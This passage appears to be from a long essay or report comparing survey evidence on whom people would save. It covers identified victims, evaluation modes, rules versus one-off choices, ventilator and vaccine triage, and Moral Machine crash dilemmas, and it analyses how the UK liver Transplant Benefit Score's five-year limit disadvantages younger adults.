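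Later research found less support for the identified-victim effect. Across 41 comparisons of giving to identified and unidentified victims, the average correlation between identification and help was only 0.05. The correlation was 0.10 for a single identified victim and −0.09 for identified groups, so identifying several people did not increase help and may have discouraged donors.

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), one of the best-known papers in this literature, reported that people gave more to an identifiable victim than to statistical ones. When people were taught about this discrepancy, they gave less to the identifiable victim but no more to the statistical ones. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) repeated the research in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* and found no effect of identification. Their confidence interval allows for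 an effect that explains at most 0.3% of the variation in giving. They also reanalysed 41 earlier comparisons, correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and estimated an average correlation of 0.002.

That last figure may be too low. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* criticises the statistical method behind estimates of this kind. The method starts with assumptions that favour small effects and then averages in a model where the effect is exactly zero, so it can pull a real effect towards zero twice. But the replication does not depend on this correction, and another study also failed to find the effect. When 1,835 Americans read about one sick child or eight, with or without names and a photograph, identification made no detectable difference to how much they said they would donate. They offered less only when the children were Russian,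 which is a reaction to the nationality that the details revealed.

Names and photographs therefore seem to have little effect on donations in general. The pooled comparisons did not include the draw for tokens or the letter about the house, so they do not refute Small and Loewenstein's narrower claim that people give more when the recipient has already been chosen. The evidence for that claim is fairly weak, however, because the laboratory groups had fewer than 40 people each and the difference in Pittsburgh only just reached statistical significance.

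### Seven features and three ways of asking

How people treat identified victims also depends on whether they judge one option alone (separate evaluation) or two options side by side (joint evaluation). In an experiment by the psychologist Christopher Hsee, some people saw only a dictionary with 5,000 entries and a perfect cover, while others saw only one with 10,000 entries and a torn cover. The first group offered more for their dictionary than the second group did for theirs, but people who saw both offered more for the larger one. The number of entries is hard to judge without another dictionary for comparison, whereas a torn cover looks bad by itself.

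*Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation* (Erlandsson, 2021) compared the number of patients a treatment can save with seven other features, in ten studies of 9,187 people in total. Participants read about medical projects that cost the same. Some rated a single project from 0 to 100 and said how much of a budget it should get. Others rated two projects side by side and divided a budget between them. A third group had to choose one of the two projects, but could use a random number generator if they were indifferent.

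Each pair of figures in the table gives the average ratings of the two projects, starting with the one named in the first column. The percentages show how many people chose that project. In the final column, that project would treat two fewer patients than its rival, so in the second study of proportions it would treat four of the five people in need instead of all five.

| Project and its rival | Rated alone | Rated side by side | Chosen, equal numbers | Chosen, two fewer patients |
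|---|---|---|---|---|
| All those in need, or 6% of them (first study) | 79, 44 | 80, 57 | 84% | 46% |
| All those in need, or 6% of them (second study) | 78, 50 | 83, 54 | 77% | 38% |
| Relatives or strangers | 73, 63 | 80, 72 | 86% | 70% |
| Americans or Poles | 70, 72 | 76, 73 | 85% | 47% |
| Identified or unidentified children with cancer | 87, 80 | 89, 84 | 73% | 13% |
| Identified or unidentified adults with COVID-19 | 70, 60 | 77, 72 | 65% | 13% |
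| Patients now or in a year | 73, 70 | 81, 58 | 99% | 80% |
| Children or adults | 69, 67 | 75, 72 | 89% | 60% |
| Healthy livers or smokers and drinkers | 64, 65 | 70, 63 | 81% | 59% |
| Women or men | 70, 71 | 71, 70 | 78% | 31% |

With three patients on each side, people preferred the identified ones in every mode, at least in their ratings. When one identified patient competed with three unidentified ones, the preference depended on the mode. People who saw only one of the projects rated the single identified child and the three unidentified children about equally, with averages of 80.1 and 79.5. When people saw the projects side by side, the ratings were 63.4 and 86.8, and only 13% chose the single child. The pattern was much the same when the patients were adults with COVID-19, although people who saw one project at a time set aside slightly more money for the three unidentified patients.

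People favored women only when they had to choose between projects. They gave a project for six women and a project for six men nearly identical ratings, whether they saw them separately or side by side, and 63 of the 75 people who divided a budget between the two split it evenly. But 77.5% of those who had to choose, including most of the men, picked the project for women. Even then the preference was weak, since 69% chose a project for six men over one for four women. Erlandsson explains this pattern, like the earlier matching results, as a search for the most defensible answer. It also fits the prominence effect.

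If these results carry over to crash dilemmas, showing the options side by side suppresses one bias, because people who can compare the totals stop treating one identified victim as equal to three unidentified ones. Forcing a choice creates another bias, a preference for women that similar people do not express when they can rate or divide instead of choosing. The strong preference for saving more lives in the Moral Machine results may overstate how much numbers would influence someone who considers cases one at a time, and the weak preference for saving women may not reflect anything people want.

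Preferences about age also depend on how the question is posed. Erlandsson's participants rated projects to help six children or six adults almost equally when they saw only one, gave the children 60% of a budget they could divide, and chose the children 89% of the time when they had to pick. A three-to-one preference for the young in crash dilemmas is compatible with any of these attitudes. Hospital triage can also combine separate and joint evaluation, as in New York, where the triage officer scores each patient separately and only then compares them.

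Showing projects side by side made the most difference when the choice was between present and future patients. People who saw only one project barely distinguished between treating six patients now and treating six in a year. When the projects were shown side by side, people gave the present patients 77% of the budget, and 80% of those who had to choose preferred treating four people now to treating six later. Crash dilemmas contain no future victims, so they could not have predicted this result, which could matter a great deal to a health service that compares treatment with vaccination.

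These studies are limited because they used hypothetical scenarios, drew participants from online panels in English-speaking countries, and had only 60 to 90 people in most of the groups that compared two projects. The strong tests also involved a difference of just two patients, so they don't show that people would treat four patients now in preference to 600 next year. Erlandsson also acknowledges that forced choice differed from the other modes by removing the option of indifference and by replacing ratings or budgets with a single choice.

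### Whether it is a mistake to favour identified people

Small and colleagues observe that, from a utilitarian point of view, lives should count equally whether or not the people are identified. On that view, favouring an identified person is a mistake whenever more people die as a result. If the numbers are equal, the preference doesn't change how many people die. Some researchers would call it a bias only when it increases the number of deaths, though Erlandsson leaves that judgment to readers.

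Defenders of the preference usually begin with rescues. *How (Not) to Argue for the Rule of Rescue* (Verweij, 2015) examines the Rule of Rescue, which the bioethicist Albert Jonsen named in 1986. The rule holds that saving people in immediate need can justify great expense, even when the same money would prevent more deaths elsewhere. Hardly anyone would abandon trapped miners because safety equipment elsewhere was better value. Supporters apply the same reasoning to patients with rare diseases such as Fabry or Pompe, whose enzyme treatment can cost up to €350,000 a year.

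Sympathy explains why an identified patient gets more attention than a future patient, but Verweij denies that it justifies the difference. An attractive mother of two may arouse more sympathy than an unemployed man with few friends, but that doesn't give her a better claim to treatment.

A more promising defence comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that a principle is acceptable if nobody could reasonably reject it. Scanlon compares the complaints of individuals and does not let many small complaints add up to outweigh a large one. Suppose, with invented figures, that €350,000 could either keep one patient alive or vaccinate 35,000 people and prevent three deaths. Before the campaign, each of the 35,000 faces an added risk of death of about 1 in 12,000 if the money goes to the patient. The patient will die if it goes to the vaccines, which is a more serious complaint than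 anyone else has, so on this view the patient should be treated.

The result changes if the complaints are considered after the event. Without the vaccine, three people will die, and each will have lost as much as the patient would have. Scanlon can allow numbers to count between equally serious complaints, so the three prevail, even though nobody could have named them in advance.

A defender of rescue might reply that counting complaints after the event would rule out too much. Air travel will eventually kill somebody on the ground, perhaps a person too poor ever to fly, and that person's complaint would outweigh the inconvenience to everyone else of banning flights. Verweij agrees that a ban would be absurd, but argues that Scanlon cannot say so without adding up the small benefits to millions of travellers, which Scanlon's theory rules out. Judging complaints only before the event is also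 odd, because if a health service sets its budget in January, a patient who is already ill has a powerful claim, while one who falls ill in February had only a risk when the decision was made.

Verweij finds a better argument in solidarity. In 2010, a mine collapse at Copiapó in Chile trapped 33 men about 700 metres underground. The rescue took 69 days and cost between $10 million and $20 million. Spending the money on mine safety might have saved more lives, but abandoning the men would have damaged the community their families and colleagues belonged to. On this view, a rescue has value both for the lives it saves and as something people do together.

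He does not think this argument works for allocating healthcare. A community may see a mining disaster as a threat to itself, but it seldom sees a rare metabolic disease that way. Solidarity also favours people whom the group accepts as its own, which could make treatment depend on how popular or well connected a patient is. A public health service has to be fair to all patients. This seems right to me as a limit on solidarity, but anyone who has an independent reason to ignore what happens after the event can still argue from the complaints people have before it.

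### When a choice becomes a rule

When a hospital writes a rule in advance, nobody has been identified yet, and this may be one reason people judge rules differently from single decisions. In eight experiments with 2,310 people, Caviola, Schubert and Mogensen (2021), in *Should you save the more useful?*, found that people consistently supported a one-off decision more than a general rule requiring that decision. They call this the generality effect.

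In the first experiment, a volcano has erupted and there is time to rescue only one of two people. Allen is a doctor who can perform a rare, life-saving heart operation, and Bob has been unemployed for a long time. British participants who were asked whether they would save Allen first gave an average answer of 5.28 on a scale from 1 to 7. Others read about a government policy of saving people who contribute more to society, with the same pair as an example, and their average support was 3.80, just below the midpoint.

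Those two versions differed in more than generality, because one had named victims and a private rescuer and the other had neither. Caviola and colleagues removed these differences in later experiments.

| What people judged | One-off decision | General rule |
|---|---|---|
| A government rescue, with unnamed victims in both versions | 5.26 | 4.07 |
| A hospital board giving a kidney to the doctor | 5.13 | 3.99 |
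| The same, with a rule limited to identical cases | 5.10 | 3.91 |
| A rescue from a fire, each person judging one version | 5.15 | 4.06 |
| A rescue from a fire, each person judging both versions | 4.57 | 4.33 |
| Throwing one person off a sinking lifeboat to save the rest | 4.55 | 3.69 |

The effect persisted without names, so identification cannot fully explain it. It also appeared when the useful person was a firefighter or a generous charity donor. It appeared again in the lifeboat case, a sacrificial dilemma in which nobody is more useful than anyone else, which suggests that the effect is not confined to ranking people by their value to society.

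One version of the kidney case is especially close to an institution learning from its own decisions. The board resolves a real emergency by adopting a general policy. Average support for giving the doctor the kidney was 4.41, between 5.18 for a decision about that emergency alone and 3.28 for a policy written with only hypothetical patients in mind. People were less willing to favor the doctor when the decision also settled future cases.

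They may have been worried about those future cases. A board could misuse the policy to favour its friends, and participants did expect worse long-term consequences from rules. But in another experiment, support for a policy that would lapse the next day was still only 4.09, compared with 4.97 for the one-off decision. Caviola and colleagues suspect that many people object to such rules in principle and mention the consequences afterwards. They also suggest that people dislike trading lives against each other until an emergency leaves no alternative, or that they want a responsible person to consider each case instead of following a formula. The experiments do not settle which explanation is right, and people might dislike what even a one-day policy signals to others.

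When the same people judged the fire rescue and the corresponding rule together, 75% supported both equally. The gap in support shrank mainly because support for the one-off rescue fell. Caviola and colleagues conclude that many people cannot justify treating the two differently once they notice they are doing so. Some may have wanted to look consistent, but 17% still preferred the one-off decision.

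A doctor can give the surgeon a kidney today without committing anyone to do the same next week, but a program that ranks surgeons first will favor them whenever the same facts recur, so installing it amounts to adopting the rule. A manufacturer likewise adopts a rule when it turns the Moral Machine's answers about single accidents into code.

None of these experiments involved software, and none tested a rule based on age or prognosis. The gap could be smaller for a criterion people consider fair, such as the chance of survival. Average support for the rules was close to the middle of the scale, so many participants accepted them. Even so, a survey that showed people both the crash and the rule their choice would create might well find weaker preferences than the Moral Machine did.

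## Surveys on ventilators and vaccines compared with crash surveys

Researchers who survey the public about scarce ventilators must decide, as the designers of the Moral Machine did, whether people may answer that neither patient should come first. Several research teams have ruled that answer out. *The perceived deservingness of COVID-19 healthcare in the Netherlands*, a survey of 1,461 people in October 2020, describes it as an advantage of forced choice that it excludes "the possibility that egalitarian values influence their preferences". This exclusion is a drawback for a comparison with crash dilemmas, because they exclude egalitarian values too.

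### Two settings and two formats

The main forced-choice survey on ventilators is *Who Gets the Ventilator?* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2021), which collected more than 75,000 decisions in 11 countries in April 2020. Patients' age and chance of survival explained about half of the choices. Eight other features explained the rest, at about 6% each on average: sex, socio-economic status, criminal record, nationality, cost to the public, days needed on the ventilator, how many people the patient had infected and whether relatives were infected too. People in areas with more cases favoured the young even more strongly, according to Ohio State University, while people who felt personally affected by the virus gave less weight to the chance of survival.

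The share that age explains depends on the cases the researchers showed people. Age can explain more when the patients are 30 and 80 than when they are 50 and 60, and it would explain less if the cases included another feature that people cared about.

Awad and colleagues' 2022 survey on ventilators let people reject all five criteria by rating none of them above both the queue and the lottery. Respondents could accept any of 32 sets of criteria, but about half of each national sample accepted either none or all five.

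| | People must choose | People can ask for equal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Moral Machine: the younger party survives in about three of four dilemmas | Bigman and Gray: about 80% want children and elderly people treated equally |
| Ventilator | Jin and colleagues: age and chance of survival explain about half of the choices | Awad and colleagues: 23–35% accept no criterion, 12–23% accept all five |

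The 23–35% in the bottom right cell put nothing ahead of the queue or the lottery, but some of them might be content for doctors to use prognosis as well. A person who gives the queue 90 and prognosis 80 counts as rejecting prognosis, although both scores are near the top of the scale. In France and Japan, people who rejected prognosis by this measure still rated it above the midpoint on average.

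The age criterion also differs from age in a crash dilemma. Awad and colleagues described it as the number of years a patient would probably live after the illness, and added that this meant prioritising younger patients. Someone could accept it purely to save more years of life, whereas a crash dilemma gives no reason for sparing the young.

### Age when people can toss a coin

A British survey comes closer to the crash format. Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues (2020), in *Which factors should be included in triage?*, asked 763 people, representative of the population in age, sex, income and education, to imagine being a doctor with one ventilator and two patients. They could choose either patient or toss a coin. In the pairs that differed in age, both patients had the same chance of survival and life expectancy. When the patients were at least 16 years apart, 71–79% of respondents chose the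 younger one.

This looks very different from Bigman and Gray's result for cars. The results can be compared by subtracting the share of people who favour the old from the share who favour the young. This difference can be zero whether or not a survey offers an equal-treatment option. In Britain, 71% chose the younger patient, so the difference is at least 0.71 − 0.29 = 0.42, its value if everyone else chose the older. For cars, about 20% did not ask for equal treatment, so the difference is at most about 0.20, even if all of them favoured children. The forced choice between children and adults in Erlandsson's medical projects gives 0.89 − 0.11 = 0.78.

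| Net preference for the young | Must choose | Can treat both alike |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 0.49 (Moral Machine) | At most about 0.20 (Bigman and Gray) |
| Medical | 0.78 (Erlandsson) | At least 0.42 (Wilkinson and colleagues) |

On these figures, format and setting both seem to matter, and by similar amounts. But the studies in the right-hand column differ in more than setting. Bigman and Gray asked how to program cars in general, while the British respondents made one decision at a time. Most people also like the sound of "treat them equally" as a principle, but many dislike tossing a coin for a ventilator. When Moral Machine visitors could express indifference on sliders, they still clearly favoured the young. If the slider results filled the top right cell, the gap between crashes and hospitals might disappear.

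Comparing surveys about the same resource in the same country holds the setting constant. In *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?*, Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2022) asked 505 people in Britain how 30 features should affect a patient's claim to a ventilator, on a scale from −3 (strongly against the patient) to +3 (strongly in favour), with 0 for a feature that should not count. Only 21% thought that being older should count against a patient, and the average rating of 0.47 slightly favoured older patients. A few months earlier, about three-quarters of British respondents in another ventilator survey had chosen the younger of two patients.

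The questions explain much of this, because the scale measures what people count as a reason, while a choice between two patients shows whom they pick when reasons conflict. In the coin-toss survey, the patients differed only in age. On the scale, people read that one patient was older than another and had to imagine the rest, and some may have pictured someone more vulnerable. Chance of survival produced a similar split. When one patient was at least twice as likely to survive as the other, 72–93% chose that patient. On the scale, 51% counted a low chance of survival against a patient, but 28% counted it in the patient's favour. Chan and colleagues suggest that this second group saw the patient as worse off and so more in need of help. They add that someone can regard frailty as a reason to help and still choose the less frail of two patients.

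Age can also stand in for medical considerations. In an earlier survey by the same team, 525 people listed features that doctors should consider, and 81% named age (the instructions had used it as an example). Of the explanations they gave, 64% were medical, such as life expectancy or the prospect of recovery, and the latter plays no part in a crash dilemma.

Surveys in other European countries found weak preferences or none when people did not compare two patients directly. Bartolomé Peral, Dülmer and colleagues (2025), in *Who shall live and who shall die?*, asked 876 people in Spain to rate 16 patients each, one at a time, on an 11-point scale of how justified it would be to give the patient top priority. Being 75 instead of 30 lowered the rating by only 0.16 points. Demel, Grassi and colleagues (2022), in *How German and Italian Laypeople Reason about Distributive Shortages during COVID-19*,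 described a shortage in which only 500 of 1,000 patients could be treated. Their 820 participants moved a slider between putting young and healthy patients first (0) and putting older and already ill patients first (100). The average was 55.8, on the side of older and already ill patients. Answers clustered around 50, where the slider started, so they may reflect a wish for equal treatment, uncertainty or inertia. The result is also hard to compare with a preference about age alone because the endpoints combined age with health and chance of survival.

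Depending on how researchers ask, respondents to medical surveys range from about three-quarters favoring the young to showing no particular preference. That range is at least as wide as any difference between the crash and hospital results in these surveys.

The British survey also tested whether support changed when saving one patient meant withdrawing treatment from another, a distinction philosophers consider important. Wilkinson and colleagues repeated three of their survival pairs with the weaker patient already on the ventilator. Support for saving the stronger patient fell from 72–93% to 58–86%, a smaller change than the one between the coin-toss survey and the scale. If people strongly resisted anything close to killing, support should have fallen much further.

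### An experiment with all four cells

To separate the effects of format and setting, researchers would have to assign people at random to the four combinations of the two, with ages, certainty of survival and wording matched throughout. The equal-treatment answer should probably come in two versions, one that ignores age and one that draws lots, because people respond to them very differently. Half of each group should judge a single case and the other half a standing rule.

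The quantity of interest is the interaction between setting and format. If p is the share of people who favour the young, it reads:

Interaction = (p in hospitals with an equality option − p in hospitals without) − (p in crashes with an equality option − p in crashes without)

A value of zero would mean that offering equality weakens the preference for the young by the same amount in both settings. If shares are near 50%, an experiment needs about 200 people per cell, or 800 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between crashes and hospitals. Detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times as many, about 3,100, because the estimate carries the full sampling error of all four shares. Testing whether the interaction differs between single cases and rules would take even more. Several of the pandemic surveys had more than 3,100 respondents, so the obstacle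 has been survey design rather than recruitment.

### Why lotteries do badly in one survey and well in another

Awad and colleagues found little support for a lottery, which more than 80% of respondents in their national samples rated below the queue. But Bodenschatz and colleagues found that about half of the Americans they surveyed wanted software to draw lots between two patients.

The lotteries in the two surveys had different purposes. Awad and colleagues described one that would allocate ventilators without considering any individual characteristics, so a patient almost certain to die would have the same chance of getting one as a patient almost certain to live. In the other survey, the lottery would decide between two closely matched patients.

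The British survey shows how support changes as patients become more alike:

| Two patients for one ventilator | Tossed a coin |
|---|---|
| Chance of survival 51% or 49% | About half |
| Life expectancy 15 or 14 years | 55% |
| Aged 71 or 72 | 65% |
| White British or Black Caribbean | 66% |

In *Race and resource allocation*, a survey of American and British adults, more than 80% of respondents chose to toss a coin when the patients' medical prospects were the same. When one patient had a 50% chance of survival and the other 40%, 72% gave the ventilator to the first. In Bodenschatz and colleagues' case, the survival chances also differed by ten percentage points, but only 32% chose the patient with the better odds. That patient was nine years older, which may have offset the better odds for many people. Most people seem to accept a lottery for breaking ties but disagree about what counts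 as a tie.

A large vaccine survey fits this explanation less well. In *Lottery or Triage?*, Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2025) asked 15,380 people in 14 countries about a clinic with 1,000 nurses and 500 doses. Half read that the clinic would draw names from a container, and half read that independent doctors would study the nurses' medical histories and select those who would benefit most. Average agreement was 37 out of 100 for the lottery and 61 for the doctors. Someone who read about the lottery could reasonably object that a nurse with asthma should not have to depend on luck, even though the nurses' claims might look similar because they all worked in the same place. Thomas and colleagues concede that their description made the doctors' task sound easier than it would be.

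Respondents rated the lottery higher here than in the ventilator survey. Americans gave it an average of 50, Brazilians 35 and the French 22, whereas none of these countries averaged above 19 for ventilators. This may be partly because nobody in the vaccine survey saw an alternative. In the ventilator survey, Awad and colleagues had everyone rate the lottery alongside six other methods, and it may look careless next to a criterion such as the chance of recovery.

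Some people are reluctant to decide by chance even when they think two people are equally deserving. Thomas and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which Dutch students had to allocate one hospital bed between two patients who would die without it. Most students said the two were equally deserving, and 36% considered a coin flip fair, but only 17% used one. If the Moral Machine website had offered a coin-toss button, many visitors who thought neither party had the better claim would therefore not have pressed it.

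Queueing averaged at least 50 in the national samples, but its popularity is just as uncertain. Buckwalter and Peterson (2020), in *Public attitudes toward allocating scarce resources in the COVID-19 pandemic*, had each American participant rate a single hospital policy from 1 to 7. Treating patients in order of arrival averaged 5.1 when the hospital had enough for everyone. When many patients would go without treatment, the average fell to 3.5, or about 42 on a scale from 0 to 100. Treating the sickest first (5.1) and saving the most lives (4.6) both scored higher. People who imagine an ordinary waiting room may like queues more than people who have just read that some patients will go untreated. But on Chan and colleagues' scale, 84% said that a long wait should count in a patient's favour, so the shortage alone did not make people reject the idea.

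### Sex, status, wrongdoing and numbers

Beyond age, the crash and medical surveys share several features, though they rarely describe them in the same way.

| Feature | Crash surveys | Medical surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women favoured in forced choices, equality preferred when available | No effect in Spain; over 75% neutral in Britain |
| Status | High status favoured in forced choices, equality preferred when available | Over 75% neutral about celebrities and politicians in Britain; slight preference for the working class in Spain |
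| Wrongdoing | Lawful pedestrians favoured, by a narrow majority even with a reworded equality option | Violent crime counts against patients in Britain, and refusing vaccination in Spain |
| Numbers | More lives favoured in both formats | 88–94% in Britain choose the patient whose shorter treatment would let others be treated |

The surveys agree most on saving the greater number, although the ventilator surveys mostly compare one patient with another and so test this principle only indirectly. Wilkinson and colleagues told people that giving the ventilator to the patient who needed it for less time would allow at least one more patient to use it afterwards. No other feature in their survey received such consistently high support.

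Respondents also consider wrongdoing in both settings, and its effect is more consistent across question formats than that of sex or status. In Spain, a patient who had refused vaccination scored 1.78 points lower than one who had accepted it, and someone who smoked 30 cigarettes a day scored 0.80 lower than a non-smoker. The effect of vaccination was about 11 times that of age. On the British scale, a past violent crime had the lowest average of all 30 features (−0.65), followed by catching the virus through needless risks (−0.41). A serious but non-violent crime was practically neutral (−0.03). Respondents in the 11-country study also favored patients without a criminal record.

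However, these wrongs differ in how they relate to the harm. A pedestrian who crosses on red helps to cause the accident, and a person who refuses a vaccine may add to the shortage, but a past assault contributes to neither. A single weight for all wrongdoing, estimated from jaywalkers, would miss the distinction that British respondents drew between violent and non-violent offenders.

People were mostly indifferent to fame and social class, but 63% of Wilkinson and colleagues' respondents chose a hospital worker over someone who worked from home in a less essential job, and 80% chose a parent of three young children over someone without dependants. On the British scale, health workers infected by their patients averaged 1.44, compared with 0.84 for other health workers. This difference suggests that respondents considered gratitude or fairness as well as usefulness, since either worker might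 save lives later. The Moral Machine could not show this because a doctor in a crash dilemma has not been hurt while helping anyone.

### Vaccines

Helping the most vulnerable often conflicts with saving the most lives when allocating ventilators, but the two goals can coincide for vaccines, because a dose prevents more deaths in people likely to die without it. In *Race and resource allocation*, 71% of participants gave a vaccine to a person with a 15% chance of severe illness over one with a 10% chance, while a similar majority gave a ventilator to the patient with the better chance of survival. To save the most lives, a rule that favours the stronger patient for a ventilator would have to favour the more vulnerable person for a vaccine.

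The preference between young and old can also reverse. In the Oxford survey that contained Thomas and colleagues' lottery question, people also chose between possible vaccine recipients who differed in age, occupation, income, risk of dying and risk of catching and spreading the virus. Respondents favoured older recipients over 25-year-olds in every country except China, where the sample was especially young. Many respondents probably assumed that an older person was in more danger, even though the profiles stated each person's risk of dying separately. Because the risk was stated separately, a purely statistical reading would be that age mattered in itself.

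Respondents in that survey also favoured key workers and people at high risk of spreading the virus, and in many countries they favoured people on low incomes. Distributing vaccine by the Moral Machine's weights for age and status would go against two of the respondents' priorities.

Occupation also matters differently in the two kinds of survey. In a crash dilemma, whether someone is an executive or homeless affects neither their own risk of dying nor anyone else's. During a pandemic, a shop worker or nurse may be more exposed to infection and may infect others, which gives people a reason to consider occupation without valuing these workers' lives more highly.

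Munzert, Ramirez-Ruiz and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritization preferences for COVID-19 vaccination are consistent across five countries*, found that respondents in Brazil, Germany, Italy, Poland and the United States supported prioritising health workers and people with existing illnesses. Respondents also favoured citizens over non-citizens and people who had signed up early over those who signed up later. The results held in both ranking and forced-choice tasks. But respondents had to put recipients in order in both tasks, so the matching results do not show that they would have rejected equal treatment.

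### Who answered, and when

Representative samples in four countries answered the same ventilator questions as visitors to the Moral Machine website, which allows a rare check on the site's visitors. Visitors rated prognosis 3 to 11 points higher than those samples did, but were polarised in the same way. This suggests that self-selection distorts the site's results less than critics might fear, at least for questions about ventilators. Some of the country samples were small, with 96 people in Mexico. The German and Italian participants were a convenience sample, 72% of them women, with an average age of 32.

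The surveys' dates make some comparisons harder. The British coin-toss survey took place in May and June 2020, at the end of the first wave. Chan and colleagues ran the survey with the scale in November and December, when cases were falling, and they think people may have believed hospitals had room. Some of the difference in answers about age could therefore come from the date. The Spanish survey took place in summer 2022, when a patient could have refused a vaccine that was not available to the public in spring 2020.

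Opinions could also change within weeks. In March 2020, when Italian hospitals were already overloaded, Germans leaned further towards older patients than Italians did, but by May the difference had largely disappeared. Awad and colleagues found that people in countries with higher death rates from COVID-19 were less likely to reject all five criteria (r = −0.67). They found no such link within the United States, either between states or as the epidemic progressed, so experience of the shortage may not be the explanation.

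## Allocation rules already in use

Survey respondents can favour the patient with the better prognosis without saying how a hospital should estimate that prognosis. An organisation that writes an allocation rule has to choose an outcome to predict, a period to predict it over and records to learn from. It also has to decide what to do when patients have equal scores or the software turns out to be wrong. The Moral Machine's designers avoided these decisions because their scenarios specified exactly who would die.

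### How Britain ranks adults for livers

In March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, changed how it offers livers. Before then, doctors offered most livers within regions, mainly to the sickest patients. Now, when a donor dies of brain death, software ranks adults across the country by a Transplant Benefit Score. About half of all livers come from donors whose hearts have stopped, and local doctors still decide who gets those.

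The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three goals that the designers considered. Need puts the sickest patients first. Utility puts first those who will live longest after a transplant. Benefit puts first those who will gain the most life from it. Each goal would select a different patient. A working group looked for the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it, and in November 2014 it recommended benefit. The score is a subtraction:

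Score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe using national transplant records to build two statistical models, one predicting survival with a transplant and the other survival without one. They then simulated the results on patients whose records were not used to build the models. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists 16 facts about the patient, including age, type of disease, several blood tests and the size of any tumour, and six about the donor. Because the donor affects the score, each patient is scored again for every liver, and the highest scorer gets the first offer.

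This score mostly does not apply to children, who have their own lists. If a liver is suitable for splitting and a child needs the smaller part, surgeons must split it even when an adult needs the whole organ. To that extent the scheme gives the young priority, much as visitors to the Moral Machine did. Among adults, however, it has tended to favor older patients over younger ones.

### What the five-year limit does

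In an invented example, two patients are waiting for the same liver, and doctors know exactly how long each would live.

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life without a transplant | 3 | 1 |
| Years of life with a transplant | 30 | 12 |
| Total gain | 27 | 11 |
| Gain counted over 5 years | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Gain counted over 10 years | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
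| Gain counted over 20 years | 20 − 3 = 17 | 12 − 1 = 11 |

The younger patient would gain 16 more years than the older one but ranks second. The five-year limit excludes most of the years a transplant would give them, while the extra two years they could survive without one count against them in full. Doubling the limit to ten years would not change the order. In this example, the limit would have to exceed 14 years for the younger patient to rank first.

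In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues attribute the five-year limit to the developers having only five years of follow-up data. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group had warned the developers that this limit would underestimate how much younger adults stood to gain.

Researchers later used records from the Edinburgh transplant unit to model the scores of 1,808 patients. Patients aged 60 or over were no sicker on average than those aged 25 to 49, as measured by the standard British index of liver disease, but their median modelled score was almost twice as high.

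| Median prediction, in days | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Survival after a transplant, up to five years | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups differ by 598 days in the first row and by only 26 in the second. Narayanan and colleagues explain that about 85% of patients survive for five years after a transplant, so almost everyone's predicted survival is about four and a half years. The designers had chosen benefit over need, but because this figure in the subtraction is nearly the same for every patient, the score ranks patients mostly by need.

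Older patients may be closer to death without a transplant, in which case a rule based on need should favour them. After the scheme began, death rates on the waiting list evened out across age groups. But waiting-list records are unreliable for predicting how long patients survive without a transplant, partly because many leave the list when they get one.

A longer period might not favour the youngest adults either. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* reports an average gain from a transplant of 4.93 years for patients aged 18 to 29, 6.43 for ages 30 to 49, 6.30 for ages 50 to 69 and 3.67 for ages 70 and over. These averages also stop at a cut-off, though a later one, so they leave out some of the years a 25-year-old could gain.

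The liver scheme's designers started from something close to an instruction to save the most years of life, but their ranking often puts the older patient first. People who favour the young by three to one in crash dilemmas might accept that instruction, since both it and their own preference would normally put a 30-year-old ahead of a 65-year-old. Crash dilemmas cannot show how far ahead people would want survival to be forecast, because nobody in them has a prognosis.

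### Complaints and the official response

The scheme's effect on younger adults became a public issue in 2023. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* put younger patients' average wait at 156 days longer than that of patients over 60. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that difficult decisions had to be made and that the system was saving lives. In November, the *Financial Times* reported that Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, had discovered by accident that a score would decide her place. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. The Edinburgh modelling supports the weaker claim that many younger patients needed very severe disease to get an offer, while some older patients could expect one before they were ill enough to qualify for the list.

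The evidence that the system saves lives is mixed. Before the scheme, 10–11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. The share has since ranged from 6% to 12%, in a period that includes the pandemic. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saves more lives than the old one, but suspect that this is due to better measurement of need or the simultaneous move from regional to national offers.

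An official committee reviewed the scheme in 2025. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations asked the committee to reconsider the weight given to age, look beyond five years and consider quality of life on the waiting list. (PSC is a chronic liver disease often diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties.) According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the draft review that September, the committee recommended a simpler score based on need, in which age would no longer count as an unadjusted variable. It also recommended a tool for calculating scores and an appeals process, which patients had lacked.

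Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-wrote published criticism of the Transplant Benefit Score. The change will take time, and in July 2026 NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* still described the score as the system in use.

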